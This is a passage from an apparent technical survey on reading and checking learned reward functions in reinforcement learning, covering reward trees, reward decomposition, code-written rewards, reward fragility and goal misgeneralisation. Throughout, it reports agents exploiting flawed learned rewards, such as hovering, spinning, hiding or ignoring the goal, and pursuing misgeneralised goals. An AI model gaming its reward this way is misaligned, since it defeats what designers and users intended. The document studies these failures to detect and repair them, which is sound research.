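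In the third stage, the algorithm grows the tree from a single leaf. It tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold that separates values in the data, and keeps the best split. Bewley and Lecue chose the split that most reduced the spread of the shares within each leaf, the standard rule for regression trees. Bewley and colleagues instead chose the split that left the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.

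The fourth stage removes rules one at a time until a single leaf remains, then selects the tree from this sequence with the lowest sum of loss and a penalty $\alpha$ for every leaf. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, set $\alpha$ to 0.005. If the loss is the share of comparisons that the tree gets wrong, as in their plots, an extra leaf is kept only if it corrects at least 5 comparisons in 1,000.

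### How trees compare with networks

Bewley and colleagues tested the method in a simulator in which the agent flies a fast jet relative to a second aircraft. In Follow, it has to turn and fly in formation. In Chase, it has to stay near an aircraft that turns at random, and in Land, it has to approach a runway. A program answered the comparisons using a hand-written reward. The one for Chase was

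$$R = -\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10\,e + 5\,|\text{roll}| + 100\,[\text{altitude} < 50]\big)$$

where $e$ is the angle between the jet's nose and the line to the other aircraft, and the square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, and the researchers did ten runs for each task and type of model. They measured how much true return an agent lost by training on the learned reward, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means no better than random. The table gives the median over the ten runs.

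| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did best on all three tasks, but trees with the new rule and around 20 leaves came close in Chase and Land. A negative value means the agent did better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. In Follow and Land, the trees with the new rule predicted the comparisons better than the networks but led to worse policies. Accuracy on comparisons is therefore a poor guide to policy quality here, as Tien and colleagues found with reward networks.

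Follow has the simplest true reward, a weighted sum of three features, but it was the hardest for trees. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees fall less far behind when the true reward is more complicated and less linear, though they say this needs more experiments. Their suggestion is plausible because a tree can only approximate a slope with flat steps. It needs ten steps to approximate a reward that falls steadily from 0 to −100 with an error of at most 5. If three such features add up, a grid with ten steps for each has 1,000 boxes, which is too many to read. By contrast, a tree needs only one test to represent a penalty for flying below a fixed altitude.

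Results for both the tree and network rewards barely changed with a quarter of the data, and about 20 percent of the comparisons could be wrong before performance fell noticeably. In the study by Tien and colleagues, far fewer mistakes did serious damage. Bewley and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and gave both models well-chosen features, and either could explain the difference. The use of trees can't explain it, because the networks were robust too. None of the comparisons Bewley and colleagues used came from real pilots.

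The features deserve more suspicion than the trees, because much of the reward's readability comes from how the features were chosen before the tree was trained. Engineers helped to choose the 30 quantities that the models received, and the list contains every quantity in the three true rewards, including the angle $e$ from the Chase formula. If the tree had received only positions and orientations, no test of a single number against a threshold could have expressed whether the other aircraft was in front of the nose.

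### What people found by reading the rules

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It correctly placed the altitude threshold at 50 and gave a low reward below it, and the trained agent broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree did not identify the ideal distance of 20. Its smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so it gave the same reward to a jet 40 units away and one 20 units away if nothing else differed, although the true rewards differed by 20. Some of the tree's tests also used features irrelevant to the true reward, such as closing speed.

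The fault doesn't seem to have hurt the agent, which did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. It would matter more if a designer cared about the exact distance, or reused the reward with an aircraft that could hold its position more precisely.

One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away, which makes no sense for a chase. The researchers traced it to the only step in that leaf, which came from the eighth best of the 200 trajectories and had received an equal share of that trajectory's good return. Tracing can also support a leaf's rule. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one of those four was compared with a trajectory that had visited the neighbouring leaf but not this one, and the other trajectory was preferred every time.

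A more serious fault appeared in RoboCar, where a car must drive to a goal whose position changes between episodes. Bewley and Lecue learned a reward from 62 people's comparisons of recordings of another agent learning the task. Under the resulting policies, the car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it, so the researchers read the tree to find out why.

The tree's first two tests were sensible, giving the highest reward close to the goal and a smaller one at medium range. Further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a corridor about 3.3 units wide around its starting line. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for pointing more than about 123 degrees away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, so in most of the successful recordings it drove straight ahead to a goal that happened to lie in front of it. Staying in the corridor became part of the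 reward because it went along with success in these recordings.

The tree also let the researchers divide each episode's reward among the leaves. By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the two leaves with negative rewards. It then explored little and collected moderate rewards inside the corridor. Two episodes near the end of training ranked in the top tenth by learned reward, but the car drove toward the goal in one and straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other. The learning curve wouldn't show this difference because it plots only the total reward.

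In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one person compared flights while the agent trained. The first reward tree learned from these comparisons gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. The researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of the training. The second tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units, and the agent landed softly. Anyone who understands the task could tell which tree was better by reading them, without seeing a flight.

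### Trees that take images

Tests of single numbers are useless for images, since the brightness of one pixel says nothing about whether a ball has hit a brick. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore replace each test with a small learned function of the whole input. In the simplest version, the probability of going left is

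$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. An input no longer lands in one leaf. It reaches every leaf with some probability $P_l(x)$, and the reward is the average of the leaf rewards weighted by these probabilities:

$$R(x) = \sum_l P_l(x)\,r_l$$

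This output changes smoothly with the weights, so the whole tree can train on comparisons by gradient descent, just like a network.

Suppose a tree has a root A, two child nodes, B on the left and C on the right, and four leaves with rewards of 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. An input goes left at A with probability 0.8, left at B with probability 0.9 and left at C with probability 0.3. The soft reward is 0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0, or about 0.77. Kalra and Brown also try a hard version, which takes the reward of the most probable leaf, in this case 1. The hard reward can be explained by a single path, left at A and then left at B, while the soft reward blends all four leaves.

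The first test of the method was on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. The true reward is 1 while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre. The training data came from random play, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart gets near the edge. Because there are only two inputs, cart position and pole angle, each node's decision can be plotted as a heatmap. The heatmaps showed that the decisions depended mostly on the angle, with no boundary near 2.4 units from the centre.

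A policy trained on the hard version of this reward balanced the pole for all 200 steps from the usual starting positions, so the problem didn't show up in its score. When Kalra and Brown started the cart near the edge of the track, the policy earned 7.7, while one trained on the true reward earned 172. They call this *silent misalignment*. An ordinary reward network trained on the same data failed in the same way, with a score of 20.7 from the edge. The tree structure made the error easy to see but didn't prevent it.

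When the inputs are images, Kalra and Brown display the nodes that lead to the leaves, because a leaf is only a number. For small images, they start from a blank picture, switch each pixel on and off, and record in a heatmap how much the node's decision changes. In a gridworld where every square shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and the digit is the reward, the root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. The next two nodes split each pair, and their heatmaps roughly traced the strokes that distinguish the digits.

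For larger images, they sort recorded states by the probability of going left at a node and show the states with the highest and lowest probabilities. Brown and colleagues similarly displayed extreme frames for T-REX, but only for the final reward, not at every node.

In Breakout, the root of the tree separated frames with many missing bricks from frames with few. Kalra and Brown found no sign that the tree responded to the ball hitting a brick, which earns points. They used the comparisons from T-REX, so this supports the earlier suspicion that rewards trained on that data track how far the game has progressed.

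In Beam Rider, one node sent frames in which a shot was about to hit an enemy ship to a reward of 1, and frames in which the ship had just exploded to a reward of 0. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy ship explodes and when the player loses a life. Kalra and Brown infer that the tree gave explosions the lower reward because of this shared flash. Policies trained on this reward, like those trained on a T-REX network, moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing.

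The explanation rests on a few frames from the ends of a sorted list, and the researchers don't report testing it by changing the colour of the flash. It is therefore no better supported than an explanation based on a saliency map. Altered inputs and extreme frames can also reveal faults in an ordinary network before any policy is trained, so the researchers overstate the difference when they argue that the tree showed the fault at that stage and the T-REX network could not have.

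### The price of soft routing

Each node in the Atari trees contains a convolutional layer followed by a linear one, so a small neural network makes every routing decision. The tree limits the number of decisions, but each decision is no easier to read than any other network's output.

In the Breakout tree, two of the four leaves never received any frames. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with a penalty that pushed each node to send about half of its inputs each way. The table shows the resulting game scores, averaged over the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme runs.

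| Game | Soft | Hard | Soft, with penalty | Hard, with penalty | T-REX network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

Every tree did worse than the network. The best tree in each game used the soft reward, which blends all the leaves and so has no short explanation. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard rewards gave the agent too little feedback. The hard reward is constant within a leaf, so an agent that improves without crossing a boundary gets no extra reward. Preprocessing can cause a similar problem by removing helpful shaping. A researcher who trains the agent on the soft reward but reads the hard one is again interpreting a surrogate for the reward the agent was trained on.

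In the digit gridworlds, policies trained on a tree's reward earned only slightly less than those trained on a network's. With four digits, policies trained on the soft reward earned 98.1 percent of the best possible return and those trained on the hard one earned 95.3 percent, against 99.5 percent for a network. With ten digits, the figures were 97.3, 92.9 and 97.7 percent. But ten digits required a tree four levels deep, with 15 nodes, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how a tree of that size made its decisions, even though each square shows only a single digit.

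These percentages are for trees whose leaves could take any value between a fixed minimum and maximum. A second type of leaf could take only values from a list of allowed rewards. With four digits, these leaves ended up giving only 0 or 3, and policies earned 71.7 percent of the best return.

### Rewards as sums of named parts

A tree divides up the states. A reward can also be divided by purpose, into a sum of parts with names such as fuel cost and crash penalty. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use such sums to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each part, $Q_c(s,a)$, which predicts how much of that part it will collect in future if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The estimates add up to the ordinary action value:

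$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why an agent chose one action over another, the researcher subtracts one action's list of estimates from the other's. Here is an invented example of a lunar lander that fires its main engine instead of doing nothing.

| Part of the reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landing | 60 | 51 | +9 |
| Crash | −10 | −18 | +8 |
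| Speed | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Main-engine fuel | −12 | −5 | −7 |
| Closeness to the pad | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Side-engine fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 51 | 45 | +6 |

The differences show that the agent expects firing to use more fuel and leave it further from the pad in exchange for a safer landing, whereas the total shows only that firing is better by 6.

Real tasks can have many more parts, and Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the game Dota 2, where the reward has over ten. They shorten the list by keeping the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here sum to 13. The largest advantage is only 9, but the two largest sum to 17, so the short explanation is a safer landing and a lower risk of crashing. To show that both are necessary, the method drops the smaller one, which leaves 9, and finds the fewest disadvantages that sum to more than 9. Main-engine fuel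 and closeness to the pad sum to 12, so the explanation includes them and omits speed and side-engine fuel.

The explanation is only as good as the estimates. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trains the estimate for each part of the reward as though the agent would afterwards pursue only that part. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that this can produce nonsensical results. In their gridworld CliffWorld, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept pushing against a wall. The treasure estimate was nearly as high for pushing as for taking the treasure, because the agent could still take it one step later. The gold estimate was higher for pushing, because taking the treasure ends the episode and would put the gold out of reach. The two estimates were based on futures that could not both happen, and the agent got neither the treasure nor the gold.

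Their own algorithm finds the action with the highest total value, then updates every part's estimate assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that each estimate converges to its correct value under the best policy, given a table of values and enough experience of every action. The separate estimates also showed why HRA failed, which its total value alone would not have shown.

All the parts in these experiments came from hand-written rewards. A learned reward network has no named parts, and training it as a sum doesn't determine what each part represents. Suppose a network has a fuel part and a safety part, and only their sum affects the predicted comparisons. Training could add any function to the fuel part and subtract it from the safety part without changing the loss, so the fuel part might respond to altitude. The names are meaningful only if each part has its own labels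 or receives only the inputs it should depend on. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment to split the reward or performed worse.

The bars also show the agent's predictions of future reward, not the reward function itself. If the crash estimate looks wrong, the reward may be at fault, or the agent may have misjudged how likely it is to crash. It is also not obvious that people can use the bars. In an experiment with 124 participants, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) found a significant improvement in understanding only when participants saw the bars together with saliency maps.

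### Concepts and programs

In concept-based rewards, labels give the parts their meaning. One network predicts a few named concepts from the input, and a simple function combines the predictions into a reward. For the feeding robot described earlier, the concepts might be whether the spoon holds food, how far it is from the mouth and whether it is pressing on the face. A reader could then check the weight on each concept.

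The main difficulty is collecting labels. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which applies the idea to text, describes labeling every concept in every comparison as infeasible and instead selects the most informative labels to collect. Robot recordings would probably pose the same difficulty, except where a simulator supplies the labels automatically.

A concept can improve the reward as well as make it easier to read, as the scratch indicator did for Tien and colleagues' robot. But the network that detects a concept can learn a spurious cue, like any other network. If it recognises food on the spoon by the colour of the bowl behind it, the reward will still look correct to someone who reads only the concepts and their weights.

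Another option is to write the reward as a program, which language models can now do. In Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023, a language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's variables and writes code that computes the reward. Eureka also trains policies on several candidate programs, shows the model how each term of the reward changed during training, and has it write improved versions.

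Code lets a reader calculate consequences before any training. Suppose a program for opening a drawer contains the reward

$$R = -d + 0.5\,[d < 0.02] + 10\,[\text{drawer open}]$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle. Opening the drawer ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. A gripper that hovers at the handle earns about 0.5 per step, or nearly 50 in total without discounting. One that opens the drawer after 10 steps earns about 10 for doing so and then nothing more. The program rewards hovering, and the reader can name the term responsible and change it, for example by turning the bonus into potential shaping. With a reward network, the same discovery would take a plot or a saliency map, and the repair would take new data and more training.

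However, the calculation also depends on when the episode ends and what the gripper can do, neither of which appears in the formula. To interpret the variables correctly, a reader has to know which drawer "drawer open" refers to and whether the simulator measures the distance before or after the arm moves. The bug in Reacher's reward involved this timing. On a real robot, no simulator reports that the drawer is open, so a camera and a trained network have to supply that value. The readable program then depends on a network that can make the same mistakes as Robometer.

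## Is it better to read the reward or to watch the policy trained on it?

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the result. Michaud and colleagues give several reasons to study the reward itself, chiefly that a goal may be simpler than the means of achieving it.

Michaud and colleagues borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A passenger being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, a reward may be easy to understand even when the policy that earns it is not. They expect this gap to widen because agents will become more capable while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now.

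Their other reasons are practical. A bad rollout doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy for it. Reading the reward could reveal a fault before anyone trains a policy on it. Someone may also reuse the reward later to train another policy in a changed environment.

### Do these reasons hold up?

The airport example is about a goal, but a researcher has to read a network that only approximates a goal. Jenner and Gleave's learned gridworld rewards stayed noisy on a board of 100 squares, even after preprocessing. The CoinFlipGoal network followed a fairly simple rule, but one that nobody intended. Michaud and colleagues also expect human goals to be too complicated to write down, so even a perfect reward network might be hard to read.

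The example also leaves out the easiest option, which is to watch what the policy does. The visitor can't follow the route but can easily see whether the car has stopped at an airport. Reading a reward may well be easier than working out how a policy computes its actions, which is a reason to read the reward rather than the policy's network. It is a much weaker reason to read the reward rather than watch the policy.

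Michaud and colleagues argue that a bad rollout is ambiguous, because either the learned reward or the policy's training could be at fault. A researcher can often tell which without interpreting the reward network. Tien and colleagues did so by checking whether the learned reward scored a good policy above the bad one.

Training a policy in a simulator takes computer time, while a real robot can damage itself or hurt someone during training. When the reward and policy are trained together, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, a policy is already available, but it can make the reward look better than it is.

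The most convincing argument for reading the reward is that people may want to reuse it. Someone who needs only a policy for the training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. But training a different agent, or the same agent in a different environment, requires a reward that works without the policy it was learned alongside.

A large advantage of watching a policy is that training searches for the reward's mistakes. An inspector would have little reason to test Tien and colleagues' Reacher reward at very high joint speeds, but the policy reached those speeds because the reward there was high. The result was also easy to judge, since anyone can see that a spinning arm isn't reaching for a target.

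### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A policy that trained alongside the reward is poor evidence about it, because people kept correcting the reward in response to what that policy did. Ibarz and colleagues point out that when an agent starts to exploit a loophole, annotators see the behaviour in the next clips and mark it down. They found persistent exploitation only after they froze the reward and trained a new policy on it, which could behave in ways that nobody had corrected.

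McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) study this problem more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They train one policy alongside the reward and call it the sampler, because it supplies the clips for comparison. They then freeze the reward, train a new policy (the relearner) on it from scratch, and measure both policies by the ground-truth reward.

Their first environment was HalfCheetah, the running robot. A program answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. The longer the sampler trained, the better it ran and the worse the relearners did.

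The mix of clips may explain this. With 8 million steps, the sampler was soon running well, so most comparisons were between good clips, while with 1 million the clips ranged more evenly from bad to good. A relearner starts by moving at random, and a reward trained on few bad clips may give it little guidance on how to improve. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it by rebalancing the clips.

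If the hypothesis is right, the best policy under the learned reward might still be a good one that the relearner never finds. In Atari, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues saw predicted reward rise as the game score fell. A low true return alone doesn't distinguish the two failures.

In the second experiment, McKinney and colleagues removed this ambiguity by calculating a nearly optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, so poor returns couldn't be due to the optimiser. The environment was a 20-by-20 gridworld with a wall across the middle and a gap two squares wide. The true reward, which ranges from −1 to 10, favours staying in the lower half, the "inside". Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

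The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons covered the outside, and the network's output there was largely arbitrary. If one outside square happened to get a higher reward than any inside square, the best policy was to go and stand on it.

Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, fixed this. In an invented example, one network gives an outside square 15, while the other four give it 4, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 4, which is unattractive if inside squares earn 10. With the average as the reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either reward, so watching them would not have revealed that the averaged one was much safer to reuse.

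Training the sampler for longer wasn't always harmful. In a 10-by-10 gridworld with a reward of 10 in one corner, the relearners performed well however long the sampler trained, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one, as measured by EPIC, after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues caution that their true rewards were simple and that the causes may differ in harder tasks.

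Other studies suggest that training a new policy on a learned reward often fails, but not always. *EvIL* (2024) reports that new policies trained on rewards from inverse reinforcement learning earned a negative return in Ant and stopped improving too early in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Combining several reward networks and periodically resetting the policy during reward learning helped considerably. Adding a shaping term helped further, which suggests that part of the problem was that the rewards gave new policies too little guidance. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), policies trained on a reused reward usually did slightly worse than the originals in a two-legged walking task, but some did better in a four-legged one.

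Passing the test once may not be enough either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but that the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training new policies for only as long as the repair took. This is sensible advice for using such a reward, but it also means that the fault is still there.

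### Planners that search for high reward

Training a policy is a slow way to search for a reward's mistakes, and a planner can do it without any training. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested what happens when a simulated robot picks its actions by searching directly for high learned reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises for it. At each step, their planner

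1. works out what a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour would do over the next 20 steps;
2. makes 256 copies of this plan, adds random noise to each, and simulates them;
3. adds up the learned reward along each copy to get its predicted return $\hat J_i$;
4. averages the copies, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}$, and carries out the first action of the average.

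The temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard the planner searches. If two copies differ by 0.03 in predicted return, the better one gets 1 percent more weight than the other at $\lambda = 3$ and 20 times as much weight at $\lambda = 0.01$. Bakshi and Bose call these settings gentle search and hard search. The planner simulated its plans with the true physics, and the researchers repeated the runs with the true reward for comparison.

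The table shows true returns in two running tasks and two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. The rewards for the running tasks came from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. For the arm tasks, the labels came from a program that made some mistakes or, in one case, from one of the researchers, who didn't know the true returns.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
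|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

Harder search on the learned reward lowered the true return in every column. With the true reward, the same planner beat the imitation policy in every task except Hopper, where it looks only 20 steps ahead and often fails to predict a fall. In a fifth task, opening a window, harder search on the learned reward helped, so the planner doesn't always find a serious fault in the learned reward.

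The drawer reward learned from human labels did worst. It had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97 percent, but hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. The person couldn't choose in 55 of the 300 comparisons. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 pairs the person couldn't decide. The planner chooses among many similar plans, so the reward has to be trained on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

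The mathematics shows why held-out accuracy gives so little warning. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation, across the planner's own copies, of the error in predicted return. Let $s$ measure how unevenly the planner weights the copies. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\, s$$

where both gains are relative to weighting all the copies equally. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best $k$ of $N$ copies, $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$. With an error spread of 1 point, choosing the best 64 of 256 copies can make the true gain fall short of the prediction by at most 1.7 points, but choosing the single best can make it fall short by 16. An error that all the copies share does no harm, because it doesn't affect the choice.

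The errors that matter are therefore those on the planner's own plans, which held-out comparisons don't test. The drawer reward trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 88 percent, but its predictions for the planner's copies correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. Combining several networks protects only partly against these errors, because networks trained on the same labels make some of the same mistakes. Their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

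The study also shows that comparing learned returns can mislead someone trying to find out whether the reward or the optimiser failed. With program labels, harder search in the drawer task raised the learned return of the robot's behaviour as its true return fell, so someone comparing learned returns would correctly conclude that the reward had failed. With human labels, the learned return fell too, so they would conclude that the planner had failed, although the same planner did well with the true reward. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept following plans that seemed good at one step but no longer did when it planned again at the next.

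The reward networks are small, the tasks are simulated, most results come from 10 or 20 runs, and the paper is still under review. The main effect still persisted when the planner used a learned model of the physics and when the reward network received camera images.

### Choosing what to watch

A person can watch only a little of a policy's behaviour, whether the policy comes from training or a planner, and most of that behaviour may be uninformative. A policy summary is a short selection of moments meant to represent the whole. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) selects states where the choice of action matters a great deal. A state is critical when the best action's estimated value $Q(s,a)$ exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold.

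Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Their algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps five clips of 40 steps around the states with the highest importance $I(s)$. These clips may all show similar situations, so a second version replaces a clip only with a more important one that resembles it. In a study with Ms. Pac-Man, people were significantly better at picking the stronger of two agents after watching these clips than after watching random clips or the start of play. The second version helped them more than the first.

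Huang and colleagues had 60 people judge two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states for each policy chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often. Those who had seen a one-minute drive or random states didn't. In an earlier study with 72 people and the game Pong, participants lost trust in a policy when a critical state showed it making a wrong move, but their ratings hardly changed when an important state was missing from the set.

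States missing from the summary matter more when the aim is to check a reward, because the agent estimates $Q$ from the learned reward. Suppose a feeding robot's reward ignores spilled food. Tilting the spoon and holding it level then have about the same $Q$-value, so the moment before a spill looks unimportant and the summary omits it.

A summary is better at exposing something the reward overrates. In the earlier example, the reward wrongly gives 0.02 for every step in one corner. For an agent that starts beside the goal and ten steps from the corner, walking to the corner is worth about 1.8 and entering the goal is worth 1. The importance is about 0.8, so the clip of the agent turning away from the goal would rank high. Once the agent is in the corner, leaving for a moment reduces its return by only about 0.02, so the summary would probably leave out the hours it spends standing there.

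Summaries are also a weak way to compare two policies, such as a sampler and a relearner. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in the most important states and still differ greatly in overall quality, so it summarises the states where they disagree instead.

### When behaviour gives the wrong idea of the reward

People who watch an agent tend to infer its goals from its actions. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes research that models this as a form of inverse planning. This inference resembles inverse reinforcement learning and has the same weakness, since several goals may explain the same actions. Also, the goal that best explains a trained policy's behaviour may not be the reward that trained it.

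In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in CoinRun, where the agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

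The reward was correct, but someone who saw only the behaviour might conclude that it was given for reaching the end of the level. A success rate could also mislead, by suggesting that an agent was seeking the coin when it wasn't. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent didn't seek out the randomly placed coin but still got it in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent.

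The agent's value estimates were no better a guide to the reward. They were much higher at the end of a level, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. They didn't match the agent's behaviour either. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A summary based on such estimates might therefore reflect neither the reward nor the policy's goal.

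More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it, while an agent that exploits a wrong reward scores well. To distinguish the two failures, a researcher can run the frozen reward network on a bad rollout and a good demonstration from the same starting state and compare the scores.

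| Likely fault | Behaviour in the training environment | Learned return of the bad rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Good or bad | Higher than the demonstration's |
| Failed optimisation | Bad | Lower |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Good | Lower |

The table is only a guide. The drawer reward learned from human labels would be in the second row, and the reward network's output may be unreliable in a new environment.

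### A procedure that uses both

Watching the policy is the better way to discover that a reward has a fault, but reading the reward is better for working out what the fault is. It makes sense to alternate between the two, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Read the reward before training anything. Plot it over the full range that the robot can physically reach, make saliency maps, and test guesses with altered inputs. This can catch faults that someone thinks to look for, such as a reward that reads the score display or keeps rising after the spoon has passed the mouth.
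2. Run a planner against the frozen reward in a simulator, with gentle and then hard search. Worse behaviour under harder search points to states that the reward overrates or plans that it can't rank. Someone who didn't label the training data should also rank about 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. When Bakshi and Bose used such rankings to limit the search, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with an independent person's rankings but in only 5 with those of the person who had supplied the training labels.
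3. Train several new policies from scratch, some of them for much longer than planned. This can catch overrated states that lie beyond the planner's reach, and rewards that worked only for the policy they grew up with.
4. Watch summaries of these policies, along with random clips and the episodes with the highest learned return. The summaries can catch wrong choices at moments the agent's estimates mark as important. The random clips can catch spills and other harms that the reward ignores.
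5. Test the policies in changed environments, and compare learned returns whenever one behaves badly. This can separate a wrong reward from goal misgeneralisation and failed optimisation, which call for different repairs.
6. If the reward is at fault, read it again in the states where the policy went wrong. Gradients and altered inputs can now identify the cue, because the inspector knows where to look. Then collect comparisons in those states, retrain the reward and repeat the checks. In the drawer task, replacing half of the 500 labels with comparisons of the planner's own behaviour raised the true return under hard search from 504 to 834, though the drawer still stayed shut in 2 of 10 runs.

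## Do reward explanations help people notice that a robot's reward is wrong?

All of these checks rely on a person to recognise a fault. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people do this, but they measure different abilities. For the feeding robot whose learned reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, *understanding* the reward means being able to say what it depends on. *Prediction* means expecting the spoon to end up behind the head. *Detection* means realising that the learned reward isn't the one the designer wanted, and *repair* means supplying demonstrations or answers that correct it.

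A person may have one of these abilities without the others. They could learn a wrong reward perfectly and never object to it, perhaps because they assume the engineers had reasons for it. They could also notice that the spoon goes too far but respond with more demonstrations that approach the mouth from the front and stop there, which might not fix the reward.

Most of the experiments measure understanding, prediction or repair. Researchers seem to have rarely tested detection directly.

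### Understanding and prediction

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) describe how experiments on reward explanations could work. They consider linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a situation, such as the distance to a laptop, by a weight and add up the results. They list six kinds of explanation, three that describe the reward's features and three that show behaviour.

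| Explanation | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | Some of the features and their weights |
| Abstraction | Broader concepts that combine several features |
| Trajectories | The best and worst behaviour according to the reward |
| Policy summary | What the agent does in selected important states |
| Reward decomposition | How much of each part of the reward the agent expects from an action |

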